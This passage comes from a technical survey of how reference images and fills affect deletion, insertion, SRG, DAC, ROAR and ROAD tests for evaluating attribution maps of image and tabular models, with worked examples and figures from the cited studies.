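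Picard and colleagues then tested the effect on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The changes in ranking mentioned earlier come from this experiment, a deletion test of more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 validation images. They used 11 references in all:

- black, a random colour, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, and the image's own mean colour
- evenly distributed noise and normally distributed noise
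- pixels shuffled across the whole image, and pixels shuffled locally
- scrambled magnitudes and scrambled phases

The insertion rankings were much more stable across these references. On a vision transformer, with nine references and 6,000 explanations, insertion was slightly unstable and deletion was as unreliable as before.

To explain why insertion was stable, Picard and colleagues measured how far each mixture lay from the nearest training image, using the network's internal features instead of pixel values. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from mixtures far from the training data, while 80% of the deletion score came from mixtures close to it. They think insertion mainly rewards maps that bring the image back close to the training data in as few steps as possible, and that this depends little on the reference. Insertion can therefore rank methods consistently without measuring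 faithfulness well.

The result for deletion is less reassuring than it looks. Most of the area under a deletion curve comes from the beginning, where the score is still high and the mixture still resembles the photograph. But which map gets the smallest area depends largely on how soon the score falls after that, and the score may fall because the mixture is strange.

The 11 references also showed a trade-off between removing information and keeping the mixtures close to the training data. Picard and colleagues measured the removed information as the drop in the network's logits while the reference replaced the photograph. Most of the references still gave the network information, since a ResNet50 shown only the reference often predicted some class with high confidence.

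### A reference that means nothing to the model

Picard and colleagues conclude that the reference should depend on the model but not on the image. They construct such a reference by optimization. They start with an image whose wave patterns have the average strengths found in the dataset, then adjust the phases so that the activations in the layer before the last are as small as possible:

φ* = arg min over φ of ‖g(F⁻¹(ρ · exp(iφ)))‖²

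Here g is the network up to that layer, ρ holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the wave patterns back into an image. If all the activations reach zero, the last layer outputs only its biases, the constants it adds to each class's logit, so the image contributes nothing. The resulting references looked very different across nine models, which supports the claim that no single image is empty for all networks.

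According to Picard and colleagues, this reference balances removing information and staying close to the training data better than the others do. But they designed it with these two qualities in mind, so good results on them don't show that it ranks maps correctly. The biases may also differ between classes, in which case the network still prefers some class when it sees only the reference. Picard and colleagues concede that the optimizer may not find the best image.

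The optimization also makes the reference neutral only as a whole. A deletion test replaces parts of the photograph with parts of the reference, and those parts may not be neutral when the rest of the photograph surrounds them.

### Symmetric Relevance Gain

Blücher and colleagues tried to make the test less dependent on the reference, rather than find a better one. They combined five fills, four patch counts from 25 to 5,000, and the two versions of ResNet50 into 40 set-ups. The fills were the dataset's mean colour, pixels from a random training image, a colour taken from the image, simple inpainting and diffusion infill. They used each set-up to rank six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet images.

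They ran the deletion test and its reverse, which replaces the least important patches first. In the reverse test, a good map keeps the score high for as long as possible, so a larger area under the curve is better. This curve is the insertion curve read backwards, provided both use the same reference. The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings for deletion and 23 for the reverse test. With pixels from random training images, deletion ranked integrated gradients above LRP and the plain gradient, while the reverse test ranked it below both. With diffusion infill, the two results swapped. Blücher and colleagues point out that anyone could promote a method by selecting a set-up that favours it.

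The choice of fill had the largest effect on the R-OMS score. The score typically differed by 0.188 between fills, compared with 0.074 between patch counts, 0.055 between models and 0.037 between patch shapes.

Suppose the area for a random order, which R-OMS measures, is 0.8. A perfect map could at best lower the deletion area to 0, 0.8 better than random. In the reverse test, it could at best reach 1, only 0.2 better. With a fill that makes the network lose confidence quickly, the random area might be 0.2, and the margins would be 0.2 for deletion and 0.8 for the reverse test. Each test therefore separates the methods well with some fills and poorly with others. In the experiments, the spread between methods correlated with the random area at 0.88 for deletion and −0.92 for the reverse test.

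Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG) adds the two improvements over random. With R for the random area, LIF for the area when the least important patches go first, and MIF for the area when the most important go first, it is

SRG = (LIF − R) + (R − MIF) = LIF − MIF

R cancels, and the best possible value is 1 with any fill. *Poly-CAM* and DiffID use the same subtraction, but the cancellation gives a clearer reason for it. SRG produced just 7 different rankings across the 40 set-ups, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The variance of LRP's score across the set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for the deletion part alone and 0.0128 for the reverse part.

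Picard and colleagues tested SRG on 12 attribution methods with 10 references and found it as unstable as insertion and deletion. They attribute the difference from Blücher and colleagues' results to the fills used in that earlier work, which they think removed too little information. This is probably only part of the explanation, because those fills included random training images, which made the network's confidence drop steeply. The number of methods may also matter, because 12 methods have many more close pairs that can swap places than six do.

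The two-pixel example suggests a more basic limit. Subtracting the two areas removes the effect of the random area, but it can't help if changing the reference changes which pixels lower the score the most. The map that ranks pixel 2 first has an SRG of 1.125 − 0.975 = 0.15 with a black reference and 1.75 − 1.85 = −0.10 with a grey one, so SRG reverses just as deletion does.

### When the map and the test share a reference

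Many attribution methods need a reference to make their maps, and a test that uses the same reference favours those maps. In the beetle example, a map made with a black reference ranks the background first, and a map made with a white reference ranks the beetle first. If the deletion test replaces pixels with black, the area is 3.25 for the black map and 3.75 for the white map. If it replaces them with white, the area is 3.25 for the black map and 1.75 for the white map. Each map gets the smaller, and so better, area when the test uses its own reference, although the classifier and the image are the same.

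For a linear model, integrated gradients gives pixel i the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the pixel's weight and xᵢ and rᵢ are its values in the image and the reference. If the test uses the same reference, replacing that pixel lowers the score by exactly this amount. The attributions therefore put the pixels in the best possible order for the test, whether or not the reference was a sensible choice.

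Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage on ResNet50 by computing Shapley values with four different fills and testing each set of maps with all four. The table shows, in thousandths, how much lower the SRG was than with the matching fill.

| Fill in the test | Maps made with mean colour | Maps made with training images | Maps made with a colour from the image | Maps made with inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
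| Mean colour | 0 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 43.5 |
| Training images | 65.2 | 0 | 60.9 | 72.4 |
| Colour from the image | 6.6 | −1.5 | 0 | 35.8 |
| Inpainting | 70.1 | 47.6 | 62.1 | 0 |

The matching fill was best in three of the four tests and nearly tied for best in the other. When the test used inpainting, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the matching fill and 0.40 with the worst mismatch. LRP scored 0.35, and PredDiff, which removes one patch at a time, scored 0.33. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that even the worst mismatch beat the other methods. That is fair for this comparison, but the 0.07 gap between the matching fill and the worst mismatch is larger than the 0.05 gap between the worst mismatch and LRP. When methods score closer together, using the same reference for an explanation and the test could easily determine which method scores highest.

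Using the same reference for the attribution method and the test is still useful for finding bugs in the method, because the test then checks the same difference that the map is meant to explain. To compare several methods, a developer should test them with references that none of them used, or report results for matched and mismatched references separately.

### What papers did in 2026

Some recent papers average over several references. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, average every score over a black image, the ImageNet mean colour and a blurred copy of the photograph. Their method, AHA, trains a network to produce maps that do well on insertion and deletion. They compare it with others on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, including MDA, which searches for the best order of patches separately for each image, and TIS, which makes maps by leaving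 patches out of a vision transformer's input. These are the insertion scores for the transformer ViT-B/16 and its predicted class:

| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.5976 | 0.6283 | 0.6884 | 0.6381 |
| MDA | 0.5769 | 0.6006 | 0.6561 | 0.6112 |
| AHA | 0.5691 | 0.5985 | 0.6660 | 0.6112 |

MDA scores better than AHA with a black or mean-colour reference, AHA scores better with a blurred one, and their averages are identical to four decimal places. The reference also changes the order of two methods under Average Drop, TIS and ViT-CX. ViT-CX masks patches according to the transformer's internal features. TIS had a lower drop than ViT-CX with black (14.2% against 17.2%) and with blur (8.0% against 9.7%), but ViT-CX had the lower drop with the mean colour (10.8% against 11.5%).

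Averaging over references makes it harder to pick the most favourable one, but it can hide reversals like these. It also combines scores on different scales, because blur raises the insertion score of every method in the table. Schinagl and colleagues report the results for each reference in their supplement, so readers can check for reversals.

AHA's training objective consists of the insertion and deletion tests, and MDA optimizes its maps for the same tests, so both have an advantage over methods that never use them. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the two tests are only proxies for the quality of an explanation and are sensitive to the reference image. They also tested their maps with MAS, where MDA did better (0.497 against 0.471), and with ROAD, where AHA did better (0.555 against 0.498).

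Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, fill in the removed pixels differently when making a mask and when testing it. Their method, SEAMS, searches for a small mask that preserves the network's output, filling the rest of the image with a blend of two altered copies of the photograph, one strongly distorted and one heavily blurred. They then test the masks by replacing the least important pixels, first with the mean colour and then with ROAD's infill.

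With ViT-B/16, the area for replacing the least important pixels first was 68.1 for SEAMS and 61.9 for the next best method, where higher is better. When ROAD kept only the top 10% of the pixels, the average probability of the class was 74.2% for SEAMS and 56.4% for the next best method. These leads are more convincing than they would be if the tests used SEAMS's own fill, but SEAMS still benefits from optimizing for almost the same task as the test, preserving the output with as few pixels as possible. Trędowicz and colleagues say that their masks depend on the fill and identify regions that are sufficient only with that fill.

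## Using a second picture as the reference

Black images, blurred copies and noise are all meant to contain nothing the classifier can recognize. A developer can also use a real or generated picture of another class as the reference. The difference f(x) − f(r) then reflects how the two pictures differ, so the test evaluates explanations of why the model answered A rather than B, the class of the reference.

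### Why an apple rather than an orange

*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for apples, oranges and bananas. A round shape is a good reason to answer "apple", but not to prefer "apple" to "orange", because both fruits are round.

Suppose the apple logit is 2 × round + 3 × red and the orange logit is 2 × round + 3 × orange-coloured, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. A photograph of a round, red apple has an apple logit of 5.

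| Reference | f(r) | f(x) − f(r) | Credit for roundness | Credit for redness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Picture of an orange | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With the orange as the reference, f(r) is informative, because it is the part of the apple's score that an orange would get too.

A simpler idea is to keep the black reference and explain the apple score minus the orange score. Shih and colleagues object that the orange probability stays close to zero all the way from the black image to the apple, so subtracting it changes little. This objection is weaker for logits. In the example, subtracting gives 2 − 2 = 0 for roundness and 3 for redness, which is correct and doesn't require a second picture.

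Even the nearest training photograph of the other class usually has a different background and layout, so GANMEX generates the reference instead. The aim is the image v that minimizes

‖v − x‖ − log R(v) − log p(v)

where R(v) is the probability that v is a realistic picture and p(v) is the classifier's probability for the other class. The reference should therefore be close to the original, look real, and belong to class B according to the model. Shih and colleagues train a generator with a loss based on these three terms, and the classifier they want to explain supplies p(v) during the training.

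They tested the references on BAM, a dataset of objects pasted onto scenes. Each combination of object and scene was a class, so two classes could share the scene and differ only in the object, or the reverse. A classifier has to use the part that differs to separate two such classes, which makes the expected map more reliable than an outline drawn by people. They divided the average attribution per pixel in the shared part by the average in the differing part, so a lower ratio is better.

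| Reference for integrated gradients | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.711 | 2.440 | 1.591 |
| Nearest training image of the other class | 0.850 | 1.254 | 0.852 |
| Random training images of the other class | 0.610 | 1.074 | 0.846 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 | 0.747 |

The 0.850 in the row for the nearest training image is probably a misprint, because in every other row the overall value is about halfway between the first two. If it should be about 0.44, the nearest training image did slightly better than GANMEX when only the object differed. All the values for differing scenes are above 1, so even with a generated reference, the map put more attribution per pixel on the shared object than on the scene.

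### Swapping pixels between the two pictures

*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* uses the pair of pictures for a path test. Its reference is a counterfactual image, a version of the photograph changed so that the model assigns it to another class. The test has six steps:

1. Train a generator to translate pictures of class A into class B and back. The researchers used a cycle-GAN, which learns from unpaired pictures by translating each one there and back and comparing the result with the original.
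2. Translate the image x into a counterfactual r. Discard the pair if the classifier gives r a probability below 0.8 for class B.
3. Keep the pixels whose map values lie above a threshold, which gives a mask of zeros and ones. Close small gaps in the mask and blur its edges, so that the swap leaves fewer artefacts.
4. Copy the masked pixels from x into r. The hybrid is the usual mixture of the two images.
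5. Record how much the probability of class A rises, compared with its value on r.
6. Repeat with other thresholds, plot the rise against the share of the image that the mask covers, and compute the area under the curve.

The DAC score is this area averaged over images and pairs of classes, and higher is better. The test is an insertion test that starts from a complete picture instead of a blurred one. Suppose the probability of class A is 0.10 on r and rises to 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95 as the mask grows in steps of a quarter. The rises are 0, 0.60, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.85, and the area is 0.67. No map could score above 0.85 on this pair, so DAC scores, like other insertion areas, need rescaling before they are used to compare classifiers.

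The researchers used four datasets:

- MNIST, which contains handwritten digits
- Synapses, which contains electron microscope images from the fruit fly brain, labelled with one of six neurotransmitters
- Disc-A, where the class depends on whether the number of triangles is even or odd
- Disc-B, where each image shows two of three shapes and the class is the missing shape

Synapses is a good case for such a test because a network can tell the neurotransmitters apart from these images and human experts can't. Disc-A shows why the second picture matters. If an image has five triangles, no single triangle makes the number odd, so it is unclear what an ordinary attribution map should mark. If the second picture, the counterfactual, has four triangles, the map can mark the one that differs.

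They computed maps with five attribution methods, each in its ordinary version and in a version that uses the counterfactual as its reference. As controls, they used random maps and a map of the plain difference between the two pictures. These are some of the DAC scores for VGG networks:

| Map | MNIST | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
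| Integrated gradients, counterfactual | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT, ordinary | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Difference between the pictures | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All five methods did better on all four datasets when they used the counterfactual as their reference. The paper presents its score as an objective way to compare attribution methods, but this comparison favours maps made with the same reference as the test, and the ordinary versions did not use the counterfactual.

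The difference map is a more useful comparison because it doesn't use the classifier. On MNIST it ties for the best score, and on Disc-A and Disc-B only Grad-CAM beats it. On these datasets, a map scores well mostly by marking what the generator changed. On Synapses, DeepLIFT with the counterfactual scores 0.79 against 0.63 for the difference map, which is evidence that DeepLIFT separates the changes the classifier used from those it didn't. Not every method does well with the counterfactual. With a ResNet on MNIST, Grad-CAM scores 0.44, just below random maps at 0.46.

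The procedure takes a lot of computation because each pair of classes needs its own generator. The researchers trained 64 generators, each of which took about five days on one graphics processor. Covering every pair of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 499,500. The classes must also look fairly similar, since translating a mouse into a tree is unlikely to work. Discarding failed translations can bias the sample of images, and if a generator learns only some of the differences between two classes, its images won't show the rest.

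### What an identical background buys

Integrated gradients gives zero credit to any pixel that matches the reference, so if the two pictures have the same background, the background gets none. Swapping background pixels between the pictures changes nothing, and a swapped region fits into its surroundings much better than it would on a black canvas. But evidence that appears in both pictures, such as the apple's round shape, also gets no credit, even if the classifier would fail without it.

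These benefits depend on the generator changing only the class. Shih and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits red, green or blue at random, so colour was unrelated to the label. Without a term in the loss that kept the reference close to the original, their generator often changed the colour along with the digit. Comparing the original with its round-trip translation didn't prevent this, because a generator that turns red into green and green back into red still recovers the original. A cycle-GAN relies on the same comparison. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* tries to limit unnecessary changes by using a type of generator that can easily learn to leave a picture unchanged.

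The effect of an unwanted change on the map depends on the classifier. If the classifier ignores colour, integrated gradients gives a colour change no credit, while a plain difference map marks the whole digit. If the classifier uses colour, the credit is correct for this pair of pictures but doesn't answer the developer's question about the digits.

A flaw in the pair is harder to notice when the generator makes a change that affects the classifier but that people don't see. As with adversarial examples, a faint pattern could move the classifier's prediction from A to B while the picture still looks like A. The pair would pass the check on the class B probability, and a map that marked the pattern could get a high DAC score. The map would be faithful for that pair but would reveal little about what the classifier uses in ordinary photographs.

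One safeguard is to train the generator without the classifier, as the cycle-GANs were, so that it can't learn the classifier's weaknesses. Shih and colleagues argue against this because such a generator reflects the dataset and not the model. When they replaced the layers of an MNIST classifier with random weights, one after another, the references from a separately trained generator stayed the same, and so did the maps. This is partly because the map can mark only the places where the two pictures differ, whatever the classifier computes. With GANMEX, both the references and the maps changed. Part of the change in the maps must come from the new references, so it is weaker evidence that the maps themselves depend on the model.

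Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, use the classifier even more directly. They change the image in small steps until its activations in the second-to-last layer resemble those of a photograph from another class, and they use the result as the reference. They minimize only the distance between activations, with no term for how realistic the picture looks.

### Healthy versions of medical images

In some medical images, black can be a sign of disease. In manometry, which records pressure in the oesophagus during swallowing, a black area can mean that the normal pressure is missing. On a chest X-ray, a dark area can be a collapsed lung. In these images, a black reference matches the pixels that a map should mark, as it did with the black beetle.

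In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) therefore use a generated healthy version of the patient's own image. They want this reference to have almost no evidence of the disease, be a plausible medical image, and stay close to the original. One way they generate it is to use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to search for a nearby image that the classifier labels healthy. The other is to use a diffusion model to add noise to the image and then remove it, steering towards healthy images without using the classifier.

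They computed integrated gradients for 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans, each with the diseased region outlined. The table shows the share of the attribution that fell outside the outline, so lower is better.

| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
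| A random healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Healthy version (VAE) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version (diffusion) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| IG² | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The healthy versions did best on manometry and brain scans, and a random healthy image was a poor substitute. On chest X-rays, the blurred copy did about as well as the healthy versions, and even with the best reference, 85% of the attribution fell outside the outline. IG² did worse than a black reference on all three datasets, although Zhuo and Ge report that it outperformed established methods on ImageNet and several other datasets. When the map was just the difference between the image and the VAE's healthy version, 87% to 97% of the attribution fell outside the outline, so the gradients filter out many of the generator's irrelevant changes.

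Agreement with an outline measures a map's plausibility, not its faithfulness. To test faithfulness, Geiger and colleagues ran deletion tests with three fills: the image's mean, the midpoint of its range, and the average healthy training image. As a control, they took the black-reference map and erased everything outside the outline, expecting consistently low deletion curves. The curves were not consistently low, and the results also varied with the fill, so they set the tests aside.

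They concede that they can't tell whether the classifier used information outside the outlines or the fills distorted the images. If the classifier did use such information, the outlines were the wrong standard for faithfulness, so these results only weakly support their claim that healthy references give more faithful maps. None of the three fills was a healthy version of the patient's own image, which would have disturbed the image least.

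Their experiment with a known answer is more convincing. They implanted a tumour-shaped object in half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect it. The untouched scan is then the exact counterfactual, r*. As they moved the reference from r* through the generated versions to black, the maps matched the implanted object less and less. They also prove, for a smooth model, that

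‖IG(x; r) − IG(x; r*)‖ ≤ C · ‖r − r*‖

where IG(x; r) is the integrated-gradients map with reference r, and C depends on the model's gradients and on the distance between x and r*. This limits the worst case, so a reference further from r* can still happen to give a better map.

To check the generated images, Geiger and colleagues used the classifier's internal features to measure how far each set of images was from real healthy ones. For brain scans, the distance was 1,240 for diseased images, 814 for the diffusion model's versions and 291 for the VAE's. For chest X-rays, the corresponding distances were 414, 348 and 388, so the generators moved the images only slightly closer to healthy ones. The VAE's low distance on brain scans may not mean that its images look healthy, because a change that affects only the classifier could also shorten a distance measured in the classifier's own features.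 Radiologists' opinions of the images would be an independent check.

### Following a requested change

A generator can also produce a sequence of pictures between two classes. Each picture should look like a photograph, whereas a fade between two photographs looks like a double exposure halfway through. Singla and colleagues' *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* uses such sequences. At each step, the developer requests a picture that should get a particular score and checks whether the model's score matches.

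Suppose the requests are for probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and two generators give pictures with these (invented) scores:

| Requested | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.024 |
| Generator 2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.194 |

Both generators have an error of at most 0.05 at the two ends, so checking only the final counterfactual wouldn't distinguish them. With the first sequence, a developer can see which visible change goes with each rise in the score. With the second, nearly all of the rise comes between the third and fourth pictures, and the other changes have little effect on the score.

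A score that follows the requests doesn't guarantee a good explanation. If the generator was trained with the classifier, the agreement mainly shows that the training worked, and it may come from changes that people can't see. The test therefore needs a separate check that the visible change matches the class, such as asking people to put the shuffled pictures in order.

### When both end-points are observations

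*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2023) studies models that predict a quantity, such as the price of a house, from a table of features. Both end-points can be real observations, and neither represents missing information. The question may be why two similar houses get different prices, or how the price of one would change if it had some of the other's features.

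The curve between two observations can rise and fall. Suppose a model values two houses at 5 million rupees each, and replacing the four features that differ between them changes the predicted price by +2, +1, −1 and −2 million. Replacing the features in that order gives values of 5, 7, 8, 7 and 5. The curve can't be rescaled by its end-points, because f(x) − f(r) is zero, and forcing it never to fall would erase the drop from 8 to 5.

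Hama and colleagues measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its endpoints. Their insertion test first changes the features with the largest predicted increases, so a good ranking gives a large area above the line. Their deletion test first changes those with the largest predicted decreases, so a good ranking gives a large area below it. For the two houses, both areas are 1.75 when the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1.

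If the features don't interact, a random order has an expected area of zero in both the insertion and deletion tests. If they do interact, this no longer holds for either test alone, but the expected sum of the two areas is still zero, so Hama and colleagues suggest adding them. The straight line cancels in the sum, leaving the insertion area minus the deletion area, as in Symmetric Relevance Gain.

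A test of the method used 391 houses in Bangalore. The reference for each house was chosen from the 20 most similar houses that differed from it in at least 12 features, and was the one with the most different predicted price. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had an average insertion area of 0.628, against 0.572 for integrated gradients and −0.020 for a random order. On deletion the two methods were almost equal, at 0.423 and 0.422.

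The choice of pairs mattered more in a second dataset, of electron collisions. The insertion and deletion areas for Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.82 when Hama and colleagues paired similar events that had very different predictions, and −0.28 when they paired events at random. The choice of observations to compare can therefore make a ranking look good on one test and poor on the other.

Mixtures of two real examples can also be unrealistic. Several features of a collision, such as its energy and momentum, depend on one another, so a mixture can combine values that no collision could produce. For one random pair, the insertion area was over 150, while the average for Kernel SHAP was about 30. Hama and colleagues traced the high value to an extreme prediction for an artificial event on the path between the two real ones.

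## When the mixtures look like nothing the model has seen

A photograph with black squares all over it doesn't resemble anything in ImageNet. If a classifier's score falls on such a mixture, the classifier may have lost the evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to the squares. The problem affects insertion more than deletion, since Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from mixtures far from the training data.

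### Two reasons for a falling score

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the unfamiliar look of the mixtures can affect a model's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average value of each colour channel, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining 10% of the pixels still contained most of what a network needs, but the original network couldn't use it.

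This comparison splits the fall in accuracy into two parts. Let A(x) be the original network's accuracy on the original images, A(m) its accuracy on the mixtures, and A′(m) the accuracy of a network trained on the mixtures:

A(x) − A(m) = [A(x) − A′(m)] + [A′(m) − A(m)]

The first bracket estimates the effect of the lost information, and the second that of unfamiliar images. Here they are 13.15 and 63.03 percentage points, so unfamiliarity accounts for about 83% of the fall. The split is approximate because the new network may use evidence that the old one did not use.

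A deletion curve shows the total change in the network's output, without separating its causes. Two maps can produce the same curve even if replacing pixels in one map's order removes the object, while the other's order covers the photograph with specks that disrupt the network's prediction. Comparing each curve with that of a random order doesn't solve this, because the disruption depends on the pattern of the replaced pixels, which differs from map to map.

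In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches of 16 × 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. As more patches went black, the predictions of a ResNet-50 drifted towards a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The model labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", which is fairly reasonable for a grid of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with the original class.

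They also checked whether a removal test could still recognize a good explanation. They used LIME, a method that switches regions of an image on and off and scores each region by its effect on the prediction. For the ResNet-50, they compared four sets of maps:

- the network's own LIME maps
- LIME maps from a ResNet-50 trained from a different random start
- LIME maps from a vision transformer
- random maps

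Removing the top-ranked regions changed the ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate in all four cases, so the test couldn't distinguish the network's own explanations from random ones.

### When the mask gives away the class

The shape of the replaced region can also reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so a removal test paints over that side. A new network trained on the painted images can learn to answer "left" when the paint is on the left, and so get every answer right although the object is gone. High accuracy after removal counts against a map, so this map scores poorly even though it marked the object correctly.

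They analyse this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the image after the replacement,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is what a newly trained network can learn about the class from the altered image. On the right, the first term is what the remaining pixels add if we already know the mask, the second is what the mask reveals by itself, and the third is what the mask would add if we already had the altered image.

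In the left-or-right example, the class carries one bit of information. The remaining pixels give none of it, and the mask gives the whole bit. If the fill is easy to recognize, the altered image already shows the mask, so the third term is zero and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the fill hides the region perfectly, the mask would add a full bit to the altered image, so the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct because the evidence is gone.

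The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network given the complete images. A second small network identified the pixels containing the fixed fill colour almost perfectly, so the third term was close to zero.

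This is strong evidence against tests that retrain the network on images with a fixed fill. Rong and colleagues extend the criticism to tests without retraining, such as the deletion test in *RISE*, but their experiment supports that less directly because the original network could not have learned what the mask shapes mean. A mask can still mislead it by looking like a class, as with the crossword puzzles.

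### Retraining the network: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues propose removing the unfamiliarity by training on altered images. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image with the original network.
2. In each image, replace the top 10% of the pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
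4. Train five such networks and average their accuracy.
5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A good map makes the accuracy fall quickly. The test takes a lot of compute. Testing 18 methods on three datasets, with pixels both removed and kept, required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks. The maps also take a lot of compute. ImageNet has about 1.33 million training and validation images, so integrated gradients with 25 steps takes about 33 million gradients before any training starts. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared 8 methods at 5 levels with 3 trainings each, or 120 trainings, and used CIFAR-10 because ImageNet was infeasible.

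In the main results, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of those gradients, did much better. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks on ImageNet. In both columns, only a tenth of the pixels remain.

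| Ranking | Top 10% kept (higher is better) | Top 90% removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 65.79 | 65.94 |
| Plain gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 63.25 | 11.09 |

Integrated gradients is the best of these methods when the test keeps pixels and the worst when it removes them. SmoothGrad-Squared does far better than the others when pixels are removed, but no better than random when they are kept. Hooker and colleagues consider the test that keeps pixels weaker because it separates the methods less.

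The shape of the maps probably explains part of the difference. SmoothGrad-Squared tends to remove whole objects, while the plain gradient and integrated gradients spread the removed pixels over the image. A tenth of a photograph's pixels shows less of it when they are in one compact area than when they are scattered, so a compact map has an advantage when the test removes pixels and a disadvantage when it keeps them. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results level with Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

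Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) object in *EvalAttAI* that ROAR evaluates a map on a different network from the one the map explains. In the earlier example of a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow, ROAR would remove the snow from all the husky photographs, and the new network would learn to recognize the dog instead. Its accuracy would barely fall, so the correct map would score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they test a different network, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, they say, that can also mean that other pixels carry the same information.

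Their test on artificial data shows how different the two questions are. Each example has 16 features, of which four depend on the label, and a large random disturbance affects all 16. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with ROAR it stayed the same until all 12 were gone, which they take as evidence that ROAR detects a bad ranking.

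But the original model does use the uninformative features to cancel out the disturbance. For example, if the inputs are x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the signal and n the disturbance, the model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. x₂ alone reveals nothing about s, but the model can't recover s exactly without it, so a map that gives x₂ credit is faithful. ROAR therefore shows which features a newly trained model needs, which may differ from those the original model used.

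### Filling pixels from their neighbours: ROAD

Rong and colleagues try to make the altered images less strange, so that retraining is unnecessary. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), estimates each missing pixel from the eight pixels around it:

x(i, j) = (1/6) · (sum of the four direct neighbours) + (1/12) · (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to 1, and direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones. If a neighbour is missing too, its value is another unknown, and we have to solve the equations together. Suppose two missing pixels a and b are side by side, and their known neighbours contribute 0.50 to a and 0.25 to b. Then a = 0.50 + b/6 and b = 0.25 + a/6, which gives a = 0.557 and b = 0.343. Even with many missing pixels, a computer can solve the system quickly because each equation involves at most nine pixels. ROAD then adds random noise with a standard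 deviation of 0.1, so that a network can't recognize the filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

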